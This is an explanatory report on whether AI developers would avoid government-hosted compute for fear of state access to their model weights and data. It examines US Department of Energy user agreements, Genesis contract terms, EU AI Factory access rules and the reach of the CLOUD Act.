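# Would fear of government access keep AI developers away from state-hosted compute?

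## What is state-hosted AI compute, and what might its tenants fear?

State-hosted compute is computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) in a facility that a government owns, operates or controls by contract. Scientists have used government supercomputers for decades to forecast weather, study the climate and simulate nuclear weapons. As AI became an industrial priority, governments began to open such machines to companies and to pay for new ones. Some security researchers now want states to build hardened sites where private developers could train models protected from foreign spies. A developer that accepts such an offer becomes a tenant, running its own work on someone else's computers. Its data, code and unfinished model are then stored on machines run by a government or by an operator that answers to one.

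### What there is to take

The valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Specialised chips (thousands of them, for a large model) process the training data, which may be text, images or measurements, and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. The developer ends up with the weights in a set of files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without repeating the training.

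In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Those prices are now out of date, and the training figures understate what a thief saves by copying a model's weights. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research, and anyone who copies the weights gets much of the benefit of that work.

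A small company could lose its whole business if someone copied its model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, points out that the trained model is many providers' entire product, and that a competitor with a copy could sell access to it at negligible marginal cost. A commercial thief would still have to find customers and avoid a lawsuit, whereas a government that wanted the model for its own use would not need customers.

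The files for a large model run to terabytes, so an outsider copying them over a network needs a long time and may be noticed. Their size gives little protection against the data center's operator. As AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes, copying is trivial for someone with unthrottled access, and a host has that access unless the design prevents it.

Besides weights, a tenant's training data and know-how can be valuable. RAND noted that training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers, but a start-up may have exclusive hospital records or factory logs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes techniques and design choices that are found in code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, some of which a person could learn from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A facility's support engineer may learn some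 of these while helping a tenant fix a failing run, without copying a file.

Protecting all this is expensive. RAND sorts defences into five security levels, from SL1 to SL5, with SL5 meant to withstand the most capable states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three with private money. SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. These are expert judgements, and the paper discloses that several of the experts work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs.

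The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of where the money would go. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. To defend against that attacker, it prescribes a network with no outside connections, buildings modeled on the rooms where US agencies handle secrets, shielded racks, and an escort for anyone who enters the sensitive area without the highest clearance. It leaves open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough without the government's help.

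Few of these costs fall much for a small tenant, since a ten-person start-up would need the same protections. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that strict security standards may favour well-resourced companies and shut smaller ones out. Even rich companies may spend too little on security. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues in an essay from its *Launch Sequence* collection that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model and lose ground if they pay for security while rivals do not. A secure site that many developers share and the state pays for is therefore appealing. But most start-ups are unlikely targets for a billion-dollar espionage operation, so they are more likely to be drawn to a public facility by cheap chips.

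### Three kinds of hosting

"Public compute" is a broader term than state-hosted compute. *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra's (2025) study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses it for any scheme that spends government funds to give particular groups access to computing, including vouchers for commercial clouds. A company that uses such a voucher is still renting from a private provider. In state hosting, the government is involved in the facility itself, and this takes three forms.

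**State-owned supercomputers** are the oldest form of state-hosted compute. In the United States, most of them belong to the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The department's report *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the current effort to join the country's most advanced scientific computers with experimental facilities and data in a single system for AI-driven research. Outsiders usually apply for time through programmes such as INCITE, which allocates time on machines including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Nagar and Eaves, 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*).

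**Publicly co-funded private facilities** put a company between the tenant and the state. The largest current example is the European Union's planned AI gigafactories. Under the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint body for supercomputing, consortia will build and run the sites and public bodies will buy computing time from them. Each site must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful of Europe's existing "AI factories". *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026), from the Austrian research portal era.gv.at, reports plans for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment, and lists start-ups among the intended users. None of the sites exists yet. Tenders for one part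 of the call were due on 3 December 2026, and EuroHPC JU has moved the deadline for the other to 4 February 2027 so that member states can finish their budget procedures. How much control governments will have over the sites depends on the contracts.

**The hardened state facility for training** is only a proposal. IFP's essay calls for SL5 data centres, costing tens of billions of dollars, that the US government would own and public-private partnerships would operate, much as contractors run the national laboratories. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting sooner by having private labs use secure computing environments at the Department of Energy.

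Several similar proposals would not help a developer that needs somewhere to train models. IFP's own pilot sites would run finished models but exclude pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of making one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build SL5 sites today, but only for running trained models, with little connectivity and fixed software. Fixed software would not suit training, because researchers change their software constantly during a project. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an SL5 site for testing models and estimates that a cluster of 128 to 512 chips might be enough, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

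The proposals also differ on whether tenancy is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* would require developers to use secure facilities to train models that pose safety risks, and the government would compel participating companies to work together on safety research. A developer could avoid those facilities only by not training such models or by leaving the country.

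### Five things a host could do

"Government access" covers several different acts, and a tenant may fear one but not another. Suppose a twelve-person company is training a model for designing enzymes on a national supercomputer. The table lists five powers the host might have, each with an invented case in which the host uses only that power.

| Power | What the host does | How it could happen alone |
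|---|---|---|
| Read or copy | Looks at or duplicates weights, data or code | An administrator copies a saved version of the model one night. The copy never leaves the building and the run goes on. |
| Disclose to others | Passes the tenant's material to another agency, government or company | A court orders the facility to give the police its backup drives. It hands them over sealed, without looking at the files. |
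| Claim use rights | Holds permission, under the contract, to copy, run or modify what the tenant brings or makes | The ministry may run any model that the project produces. It never asks for one, but an investor finds the clause and lowers the offer. |
| Cut off access or block removal | Stops the work, or keeps the results from leaving | Officials reassign the machines to flood forecasting halfway through the run. Nobody has opened a file. |
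| Influence research | Attaches conditions to what the tenant studies, publishes or builds | The committee that allocates time will renew the grant only if the company publishes its methods. |

A defence against one of these may not protect against the others. Encryption that hides data from the operator would stop the administrator in the first row, but the operator could still switch the machines off. A contract without use rights would satisfy the investor but wouldn't change the administrator's access.

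What a host can learn about its tenants depends on its level of access. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), an ordinary compute provider has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. From these it could probably work out whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing the job has used. It cannot check what data went into the training unless it has direct access to the customer's code and data. The worry about weights therefore applies to hosts that have such direct access or could give it to themselves.

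Influence is the least dramatic of the five powers and the easiest to document. Nagar and Eaves report that companies can use EuroHPC's supercomputers for free if they commit to publishing their results. AI from the gigafactories will have to follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore more such conditions, so that public money does not simply enrich a few firms. A company might well turn down free computing because it would have to publish its results, even if it did not suspect that officials would steal its model. Facilities' rules on publication and use rights vary a good deal.

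### Which government, and compared with what?

Up to three kinds of government may be able to reach a tenant's work. The host state provides the facility or has jurisdiction over it. The home state has jurisdiction over the tenant or its parent company. A third state is any other government that can obtain the data. If an Italian start-up trains a model at a Finnish site that runs on an American cloud company's services, Finland is the host state and Italy is the home state. The United States is a third state, because its CLOUD Act lets authorities demand data that American providers hold abroad. For a purely domestic tenant, the host and home states are the same, and that government could already search the tenant's offices. A foreign-owned tenant may be giving the host state its first practical means of reaching the model.

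Firms may be absent from a public facility for reasons other than fear. A firm is deterred only if it is allowed to use the facility and declines; otherwise it is excluded. The gigafactories will serve users who live or are based in the participating states, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), so the absence of a company with no European base will not be evidence of fear. Other firms will stay away because the machines are too small for them. Nagar and Eaves calculated that the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource offered computing power equal to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the whole country. A firm that needs more than its share of that has a reason to go elsewhere, whether or not it fears government access.

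Going elsewhere does not take a developer out of the government's reach. Commercial clouds keep records that authorities can demand, and they can suspend a customer. The Federation of American Scientists wants the White House to examine whether existing laws, such as the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, leave gaps in the government's ability to respond to AI threats, including its access to models for safety tests. It has not settled how far those laws reach, but they apply to private companies wherever they keep their weights. What should count against a state facility is therefore the additional exposure, meaning the extra chance of harmful government access compared with renting privately:

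*additional exposure = chance of harm at the state facility − chance of harm at a private one*

In an invented example, a company faces a 2 per cent chance over five years that a government harmfully obtains its weights from a commercial cloud, and a 3 per cent chance at a state facility. The state facility adds one percentage point of risk. If the harm would cost the company $10 million, the added risk costs it $100,000 on average, and a computing discount worth more than that would make the state facility the better deal. A company that refused because of the full 3 per cent would overstate the added risk, since it would face a 2 per cent chance in the commercial cloud anyway.

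The difference can also be negative. A hardened site might raise the host state's chance of reading a model but cut a hostile third state's chance by more, which is the trade the SL5 proposals offer. State hosting could also increase the threat from third states by making the site a more attractive target than an ordinary cloud. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that placing commercial AI work beside the national laboratories' unclassified research systems creates grey zones, where one intrusion could yield both a company's secrets and hints about nuclear-related capabilities.

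Nobody can look these probabilities up, so a company acts on the difference it believes exists between them. That difference also depends on where the company would otherwise run its models. Moving the same model into the same state facility would probably add more exposure for a large laboratory with its own data centres than for a start-up that rents from a commercial cloud. The start-up has already accepted an outside operator and the legal demands that come with one.

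## What do public facilities' rules let the host see, use and influence?

How much exposure a state facility adds depends first on what its rules let its staff do. The US Department of Energy (DOE) is a useful case because its national laboratories already let companies run work on their supercomputers under published terms. A company accepts a monitoring notice when it logs in. It also signs a user agreement that sets the price and determines what the company may keep secret. If DOE is funding a joint project, as it does under the Genesis Mission, the company signs further contracts that give the government licences to the resulting models.

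### The login notice

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, home of the Frontier supercomputer, applies DOE's standard user warning to sensitive data, including proprietary code and data. Its *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024) includes the warning in full. Under the warning, users have no "explicit or implicit expectation of privacy". Staff may intercept, record, copy or inspect any file on the system and disclose it to DOE, law enforcement and officials of other agencies, "both domestic and foreign". Authorised staff of the site or the department decide when to do so, and users consent by logging in. The warning has no exception for trade secrets.

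The notice covers two of the five powers a host might have: reading or copying a tenant's material, and disclosing it to others. It doesn't give DOE the right to use that material. For example, an administrator who copies a tenant's weights during a security investigation has the tenant's consent to look at them, but the notice doesn't allow DOE to run the model for its own purposes. Other laws may also limit what staff can disclose, even if the user has accepted the notice.

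Companies at Oak Ridge must also accept a general computing policy. According to OLCF, the contractor that runs the laboratory may monitor all activity on its systems, open any file or email, and pass what it finds to authorised individuals or investigative agencies. It may do so without prior notice or the user's consent, and for three years after the user's access ends. There should be little left to read for most of that time, because OLCF deletes a project's data 90 days after the project ends and gives sensitive projects 30 days to purge theirs. But OLCF concedes that nobody can securely delete a file from its archive, which spreads data over many disks, tapes and servers, and it tells users not to keep sensitive data there for long.

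A company also shares the machine with other users. Sensitive and open projects run at the same time, and foreign nationals may be logged in while the company's code is running. The system restricts each user to their own part of the machine. A company that wants more separation can reserve the whole machine, but OLCF then charges all of it to the company's allocation, so a small tenant could use up its allocation in hours.

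Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory inspects users' files more routinely. Under Livermore Computing's *Policies and Procedures*, staff periodically copy all files to archival storage and may review any program or data at any time. They must also check random samples of unclassified files at unannounced intervals. Livermore allows proprietary data on its machines only for work that DOE sponsors, so a start-up could not simply rent time there.

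The notice permits staff to look, but that isn't evidence that they do. These laboratories say they monitor because of attacks, waste, misuse and crime, and copying the weights of a tenant that follows the rules wouldn't help with any of those. But the notice doesn't limit staff to those reasons, so a tenant that trusts today's administrators but worries about a future government would have no clause to rely on.

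### Free computing or trade secrets

A company that wants time on a DOE machine usually has to choose between two standard contracts, one free and one paid. Both appear on the site of NERSC, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in Berkeley, and DOE uses the same forms across its facilities.

Under NERSC's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), neither side pays the other. In return for access, the user gives the government unlimited rights in the technical data that the user first produces or "specifically" uses in the work. The government may use, copy or disclose that data for any purpose and let others do the same. The user can still use its own results privately. It brings any trade secrets at its own risk, because DOE will treat them as ordinary technical data however they are marked.

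The 2016 agreement does not mention model weights, but it defines technical data as recorded scientific or technical information in any form, which would seem to include them. If so, a start-up that uploads its own base model and improves it at NERSC gives the government unlimited rights in both versions. Software that a company licenses from someone else and leaves unmodified is exempt, along with the data that comes with it. An open model might qualify for that exemption, but a start-up's modified version of it would not.

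These rights cover data that the government might never hold. The user has to deliver only what its proposal specifies or what the staff need for the work, and must remove its files at the end. NERSC may keep backup copies until it overwrites them.

NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) is for companies that want to keep their results. They pay the full cost, at least partly in advance, and may not use federal money. The main differences are these:

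| | Free, non-proprietary | Paid, proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets brought in | Government gets unlimited rights | Government and contractor keep them to themselves if properly marked |
| Data made there | Government gets unlimited rights; user may not mark it as proprietary | User may mark trade secrets, but must agree on a list of results to publish |
| Inventions | User can take title; government keeps a free licence and can sometimes force the user to license others | User can take title; government licence covers only what becomes part of the facility |
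| Public from the start | Title and scope of the work | Title and scope of the work |
| Inspection | Unrestricted, to check compliance | Unrestricted, to check compliance |

The last row matters most for a company worried about its host. Paying gets the company a promise that the host will not disclose the company's secrets outside the government and DOE's contractor. DOE and the contractor can inspect every file whether or not the company pays, and the promise does not stop one part of the government from showing the data to another.

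Under the paid agreement, a company must also mark its secrets and remove them before the agreement ends. If it leaves technical data behind, the government gets unlimited rights in that data, including trade secrets, with an exception for backups. The marking rules suit paper documents, with a legend on the cover and a note on each page, so a company would have to ask how to mark several terabytes of weights.

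A large company might negotiate such clauses away, but a start-up in a hurry probably couldn't. Changes to the sections on data, inventions, scheduling and termination need approval from a DOE contracting officer, and both forms carry a warning in capital letters that requesting changes will probably delay access. DOE suggests other kinds of research agreement for users who need more flexibility.

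The main attraction of a public machine for a small AI company is cheap computing, but under the free agreement the company gives up its secrets. If it pays to keep them, it loses most of the price advantage and has to compare DOE's full-cost rate with what a commercial cloud would charge.

### Weights in the Genesis contracts

Weights do appear in the newest contracts from the US Department of Energy (DOE). Its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), posted on 2 July, are templates for government-funded collaborations under the Genesis Mission. A company that signs one receives public money, and often a national laboratory's data and expertise, so the government naturally gets more in return than a landlord would. The contracts are therefore a poor guide to what DOE would ask of a company that only paid rent for a secure training site, but they do show how its lawyers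 currently treat a model.

For each project, the company, which the contracts call the awardee, signs a funding agreement with DOE that has one appendix on patents and another on data. The company then signs a project agreement with its partners. If a partner is a DOE laboratory, DOE prefers a standard "bridge agreement", and the two sides can add a data use agreement with detailed terms for AI.

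The central term, "AI Artifact", means any dataset, code, model (expressly including its weights), prompt, output or documentation that someone creates, uses or improves in the project. A base model that a start-up trained years earlier therefore becomes an AI artifact once the project uses it. The data use agreement separates background artifacts, which a party owned or controlled beforehand, from project artifacts, which the parties develop during the work. The government's broader licences apply only to project artifacts.

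The data appendix comes in two versions, Open and Proprietary. Under the Open version, the government gets unlimited rights in all the data the company delivers, and can publish a delivered model the next day. One form of the bridge agreement goes further. It requires the company and the laboratory to release everything they generate, including weights, under an open-source licence, and bars either from bringing in anything it considers proprietary.

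The Proprietary version protects two kinds of data differently. The company may mark trade secrets it developed with private money as limited rights data, which are protected with no end date. The government can copy and use these internally, but needs the company's written permission to disclose them elsewhere. It may still show them in confidence to support contractors, including the national laboratories, and to non-profit research institutions for evaluation.

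The company can mark data and models made during the project as protected. The government must then keep them within its own agencies and contractors for a fixed number of years, after which it has unlimited rights. The data appendix leaves the number of years blank for DOE to fill in, while the data use agreement sets it at five. Some material gets no protection, including summary reports, general performance results and any research data that appear in publications.

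A general-purpose language model from five years ago, in 2021, has almost no commercial value today, so a company might not mind if the government published one of that age. Data can keep their value longer, and a careful set of measurements from 2021 may still be worth training on. DOE gets unlimited rights in the project's curated datasets on the same schedule as in the project's models.

**Rights in what the company delivers.** The government's unlimited rights under both versions apply to delivered data, so they don't cover a saved version of the model that never leaves the company's own servers. The project's milestones determine what the company must deliver. In the sample schedule, the second milestone is a curated dataset, which would usually go to the American Science Cloud, a DOE platform for sharing data and models with researchers. The third is a working AI model, which the company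 must make available to the scientific community through the same platform. A start-up could hardly complete such a project without giving the government its model in some form.

The standard bridge agreement gives the laboratory, the company and the government unlimited rights in any information the collaboration generates, whether or not it is delivered, unless someone has marked it as protected. If an engineer leaves an unmarked training log or unmarked intermediate weights in a shared folder, the company could lose rights it would have kept by marking the file.

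Under the data use agreement, the laboratory and the other partners may use a company's background artifacts, such as its base model, free of charge but only for the project. The company can revoke this licence. The partners may use project artifacts both for the project and in their own non-commercial research.

The agreement has two options for deploying the finished model. Under Option 1, the company may deploy it in the United States. DOE and the laboratory each keep a permanent, irrevocable licence to use, modify and distribute the project artifacts, but they promise not to distribute non-public material outside the government for two years after the project ends, except to contractors who sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Option 2, DOE and the contractor that runs the laboratory deploy the model. The company keeps the right to use it, but may not distribute the project's artifacts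 to anyone except its own support contractors, and this restriction has no time limit. Option 2 could put a start-up whose product is the model out of business, even if it owns the weights.

The ownership terms are more generous to the company. Each side owns what it develops alone, and they jointly own what they develop together. The terms for fine-tuned models come in three variants: the developer owns the weights, both sides own them, or the laboratory owns the architecture and training code while the company owns the task-specific weights. But an investor can learn little from the ownership terms without reading the licences, because DOE can hold a permanent right to use and distribute a model that the start-up wholly owns.

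As is usual in federal research, the company can keep its inventions and the government gets a free licence to use them. Both patent appendices expressly extend that licence to the American Science Cloud and to developing and distributing AI models for science.

### One model over six years

Suppose a nine-person company has spent its investors' money on a model that predicts how battery materials degrade. It joins a Genesis project to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a national laboratory's test records. The company negotiates fairly well and gets the Proprietary data terms with five years of protection, sole ownership of the fine-tuned weights, and Option 1 for deployment. It marks everything correctly. The fine-tuned model is ready after nine months, and the project ends after twelve.

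| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| **Day one** | The laboratory may use it for the project only. The government has a copy only if the company provides one. | Does not exist yet. |
| **Year three** | The project licence has run out. If the company delivered a copy to DOE as limited rights data, the government may still use it internally. | The company owns it and can sell it in the United States. DOE and the laboratory can use and modify it, and must keep the weights within the government and its contractors. |
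| **Year six** | Anyone who wants to keep using it under the data use agreement needs a new licence. | Five years after the model was made, the government gets unlimited rights and may publish the weights. |

One problem the table doesn't show arises at the end of year three, when DOE's two-year promise not to distribute the model runs out but the five-year protection still has almost three years left. The data use agreement makes protective markings subject to the deployment licences, which suggests that DOE could then start distributing the model. The protection notice in the funding agreement has no such exception. The funding agreement sets an order of precedence for conflicts between its own parts, but that order doesn't cover the data use agreement. A company would want DOE to agree in writing on the date when distribution could begin.

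A harder problem is that the two columns overlap. The contract separates background from project artifacts, but fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights, so the finished file contains most of what the base model learned and can't be divided that way. In year six the government may publish that file, although the data use agreement requires a new licence for anyone to continue using the base model.

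The milestone terms make this worse for the company. Before DOE pays for the finished model, the company must certify that, to its knowledge, it has enough rights in every component, expressly including pre-trained models, to allow deployment on the American Science Cloud. A company that signed this would find it awkward to argue later that it never licensed its base model for that purpose.

The company could avoid giving the government the base model by training an adapter, a small separate file of weights that changes the base model's behaviour, and delivering only that file. But an adapter does nothing by itself, and DOE might reasonably refuse to accept it as a working model.

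The sample contracts also have two problems that could affect protection for weights. First, the definition of limited rights data leaves out computer software. The appendix defines a separate category for privately developed software but has no protective notice for it, so a company would want to know which category its weights belong to. The data use agreement treats models as a form of data, which helps. Second, another clause gives the government unlimited rights in delivered data that lack the "Protected Rights Notice", but the paragraph it cites contains the limited rights notice instead. This looks like a drafting mistake, and an unlucky company could lose protection for its base model because of it. DOE expects to negotiate some of the terms, so a start-up with a good lawyer could get both problems fixed.

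Even if its secrets stay safe, the company may face a commercial problem in year three. Researchers will have access to the model through the American Science Cloud, perhaps only by sending it questions, which would keep the weights confidential. But if the company hoped to charge battery researchers, many of them would now have another way to use its product.

### The terms of Europe's AI Factories

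The European Union asks for much less, at least in its published summary. Its AI Factories are supercomputing centres that offer computing time and technical help to companies and scientists. Access through its calls is free, according to EuroHPC JU, and users generally agree to acknowledge the facility in related publications, take part in dissemination events, and submit a report when their allocation ends. The conditions vary from call to call.

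Free access is mainly for small companies. *Access calls for AI Factories*, from the Finnish supercomputer centre LUMI, restricts the free industrial track to small and medium-sized AI companies, including start-ups. Other industrial users can pay for time. A European start-up can therefore get free time without giving the government unlimited rights in the results, which DOE's standard forms require in exchange for free time. Acknowledging the facility in publications is also a small burden for a company that doesn't publish, so the commitments seem lighter than those of the older EuroHPC arrangement that Nagar and Eaves describe, under which companies got free time if they agreed to publish.

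None of these commitments gives EuroHPC JU or a member state a licence over a tenant's model. This is encouraging but weak evidence about ownership, because a contract would not set out the host's rights in a summary of users' duties. The binding terms are in other documents. *Access to EuroHPC Systems* cites two EU regulations and EuroHPC JU's own Access Policy as the basis for allocating time, and applicants also have to read the terms of their particular call. Before uploading a valuable model, a start-up should check in those documents who owns the results and who has to keep them confidential. It should ask the same questions of the centre that runs the machine, whose administrators may have their own user rules. Even full ownership under the contract would not prevent those administrators from opening the tenant's files.

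The final report could also help a competitor if it details which methods worked, so it matters who will read it and whether the company can leave things out. A few sentences on what the company did and how much computing it used would reveal little.

### Steering the work and stopping it

A host can learn about a tenant's plans and influence them without opening a file. Under both of NERSC's agreements, a company must describe its intended work in its application without including secrets, and the project's title and scope may become public even if the company pays full price. Competitors could learn a good deal from a title such as "Fine-tuning a language model for analogue chip layout". The facility's director or DOE then approves or rejects the proposal, and the company cannot appeal. If the proposal is approved, NERSC alone decides when the company's jobs run.

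In Europe the amount of scrutiny depends on how much computing the company wants. Small allocations come through EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Companies submit a brief application explaining its relevance, staff check eligibility and technical fit in the order that applications arrive, and successful applicants can start within two working days. There is no competition between projects, so officials have little opportunity to favour one kind of research over another. The allocations are small and last three months at most. According to LUMI, experienced users can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours with approval in four working days. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour, so that is about 100 chips for three weeks.)

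Anyone who needs more has to use the Large Scale track, which has fixed cut-off dates and a formal evaluation. According to a presentation by EuroHPC JU (2026), the AI Factories Industrial Innovation Group handles selection for industrial projects. The Factories also specialise in areas that EuroHPC JU (2025) describes as serving "strategic sectors". A start-up adapting a small model can largely ignore these priorities, but one that wants to train a large model from scratch has a reason to present its project as something the evaluators will like, and perhaps to change the project to suit them.

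The Genesis contracts give the host much more influence, because DOE is paying for the work. In the version with milestone payments, each milestone has completion criteria. DOE has ten business days to accept or reject what the company delivers, and pays only after accepting it. Money for later milestones depends on that approval and on whether funds are still available. After six months the company assesses its own progress in writing, and DOE decides whether the project continues. DOE can also end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and its officer then decides how much, if anything, to pay for unfinished work.

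The nine-person battery company may need the next payment to cover salaries, so it would find a suggestion from DOE hard to refuse. Judging by optional wording in the sample criteria, DOE might ask for a model that users can interpret and control, that resists adversarial attacks, and that fits smoothly into the American Science Cloud. These requests are reasonable, but meeting them could take months of engineering that the company's commercial customers never asked for.

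The contracts place some limits on DOE. Its technical representative cannot order work outside the agreed scope or changes that would affect the project's cost or schedule. DOE may not unreasonably withhold acceptance of a milestone, and if it rejects one, it must explain why and give the company a chance to fix the problem. The company's position is much like that of any small supplier with one large customer. A company could avoid that position by renting computing time from a public or private host and taking no project money.

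Publication review poses a limited threat to developers. Under NERSC's free agreement, each side sends the other drafts for comment 14 days before publication. The Genesis bridge agreement allows 30 days for written objections, which the publishing side must consider but need not accept. Press releases, however, require DOE's approval. The data use agreement requires safety testing before release for models that could enable serious harm, such as the design of pathogens, and the parties may decide to restrict access to them. This might constrain a biology company that planned to publish its model weights, but probably not a battery company.

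DOE may also review a Genesis project's results at any time to determine whether they should be classified, a power that an ordinary customer would lack. If they should, the company has to forward all the classified material to DOE. The department says it does not expect this to happen, and Genesis projects are meant for research that can be published, so the risk is remote for most start-ups. It is more serious for a company modelling nuclear materials, which could lose the ability to sell what it had built.

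A simple loss of access is more likely. Either side can end a NERSC user agreement on 30 days' notice for any reason, and NERSC can end it immediately if it decides that a user has broken its policies. If NERSC immediately ended a paid agreement in the middle of a run, the company might have no chance to remove its weights before the rule about files left behind gave the government unlimited rights in them. The data clause has no grace period for an immediate termination. A company can reduce the damage by copying its saved weights out of the facility throughout the run and by asking, before it signs, for a guaranteed period to retrieve and delete its files.

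## What can governments already demand when a developer rents privately?

Staff at a Department of Energy supercomputer can open a company's files because the company consented when it logged in. A commercial cloud customer hasn't given the government that consent, so officials usually need a legal order to get its weights. They can serve the order on the cloud provider or the developer. They can also pressure the developer through its contracts and its other customers, without accessing its files.

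American prosecutors have little need for the cloud provider when they want an American developer's files. They can subpoena the files or search the company's offices with a warrant, and US courts don't let a company refuse a subpoena because the files would incriminate it. Officials need the provider when the developer is abroad, or when they don't want the developer to find out.

### How the CLOUD Act works

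In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York signed a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that American warrants did not apply abroad and that copying a file in Ireland was a search in Ireland. The government answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from within the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. A month later, Congress settled the question in the government's favour by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, and the justices dropped the case as moot.

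The CLOUD Act amended the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when email and cloud providers must give customers' data to the government. A provider now has to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is. Control is the broadest of these terms, and may include a file on someone else's server if the provider has the right or the practical ability to get it, as a parent company usually does with its subsidiary's files.

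The CLOUD Act can therefore reach European subsidiaries of American cloud companies, according to *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a white paper by the law firm CMS. It can also reach European providers that sell to customers in the United States. The Dutch cyber security centre has even suggested that a European company could be covered because it employs Americans who have access to the data. Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act* says that any company with "minimum" contacts with the US economy may fall under the law. Microsoft has an interest in making this point, since European customers have less reason to leave for a local rival if the same law covers both.

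To get the content of a customer's files, a US investigator normally needs a warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime. The warrant has to name particular places and things. If the data are abroad, the prosecutor also needs approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. The text of the 1986 law lets investigators get some content with only a subpoena or a court order, if it is more than 180 days old or belongs to a customer of a remote computing service. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails of any age, and Microsoft says it releases content only in response to a warrant or court order. A subpoena is enough for names and other subscriber details.

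The CLOUD Act lets the provider ask the court to cancel or narrow the order if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that complying would risk breaking a foreign country's law. That country must also have a data-sharing agreement with the United States. The judge then weighs the interests of both governments and the penalties the provider could face abroad.

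Britain has had such an agreement in force since October 2022, and Australia has one too. These executive agreements let each country's police send orders straight to the other's providers in serious criminal cases, and neither side may use its agreement to target the other's people or companies. The EU has no agreement, so a provider protecting a French or German customer would have to rely on comity, an older and vaguer doctrine under which US courts may defer to foreign law. CMS knew of no cloud provider that had needed to test it in court. Negotiations between Brussels and Washington were well advanced before 2025 and have since frozen, according to participants in workshops that DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* describes. (Microsoft supported that paper.)

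The CLOUD Act doesn't authorise bulk collection or require a provider to decrypt anything. A developer that holds its own encryption keys can therefore leave the provider with nothing readable to hand over, at least while the files are in storage. Microsoft is right that the Act doesn't permit the United States to conduct economic espionage, but the Act has no exception for foreign companies' trade secrets, which Microsoft says the United States can't access either. If prosecutors suspected that the founder of a Belgian start-up had stolen a base model from a former employer in California, for example, they would want the start-up's weights for comparison, and a judge could well find probable cause.

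### Do model weights count?

The Stored Communications Act may not cover model weights. Congress wrote it for email and for companies that sent data such as payroll records to another company's mainframe for processing, and no US court appears to have ruled on whether it applies to a trained model.

The more natural reading is that it does, at least on a commercial cloud. The statute covers services that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which fairly describes a company renting out AI chips. It applies to electronic communications that a customer sends to the service and to whatever the service's computers create by processing them. "Electronic communication" includes almost any transfer of data. On that definition, a start-up that uploads its training data has sent the cloud an electronic communication, and the cloud's computers create the weights by processing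 it.

But a court could decide that a file nobody sent to anyone isn't a communication, especially if the developer delivered its data on physical drives. A data centre that serves a single AI lab may not be offering anything to "the public" either. Judges do consider such details. The law firm ZwillGen (2023) reports that in 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees national security surveillance, examined an unnamed company's services one at a time before ruling that a related law did not cover the company.

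A developer would gain little from a ruling that weights fall outside the statute. Prosecutors could still search a server in the United States with an ordinary warrant, and might subpoena files that an American company controls abroad. The developer would also lose some protection, because the statute bars cloud providers from voluntarily giving customers' content to the government, except in emergencies and a few other cases. A start-up worried about informal access is therefore probably better off if the statute covers its weights.

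### How often it happens

Microsoft holds data for French schools, town halls and other public bodies. On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told a French Senate hearing that he could not guarantee under oath that the company would never pass this data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. He added that this had never happened. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, he explained that Microsoft can refuse legally unfounded requests but has to comply with valid ones. It also needs the US authorities' permission before telling the customer.

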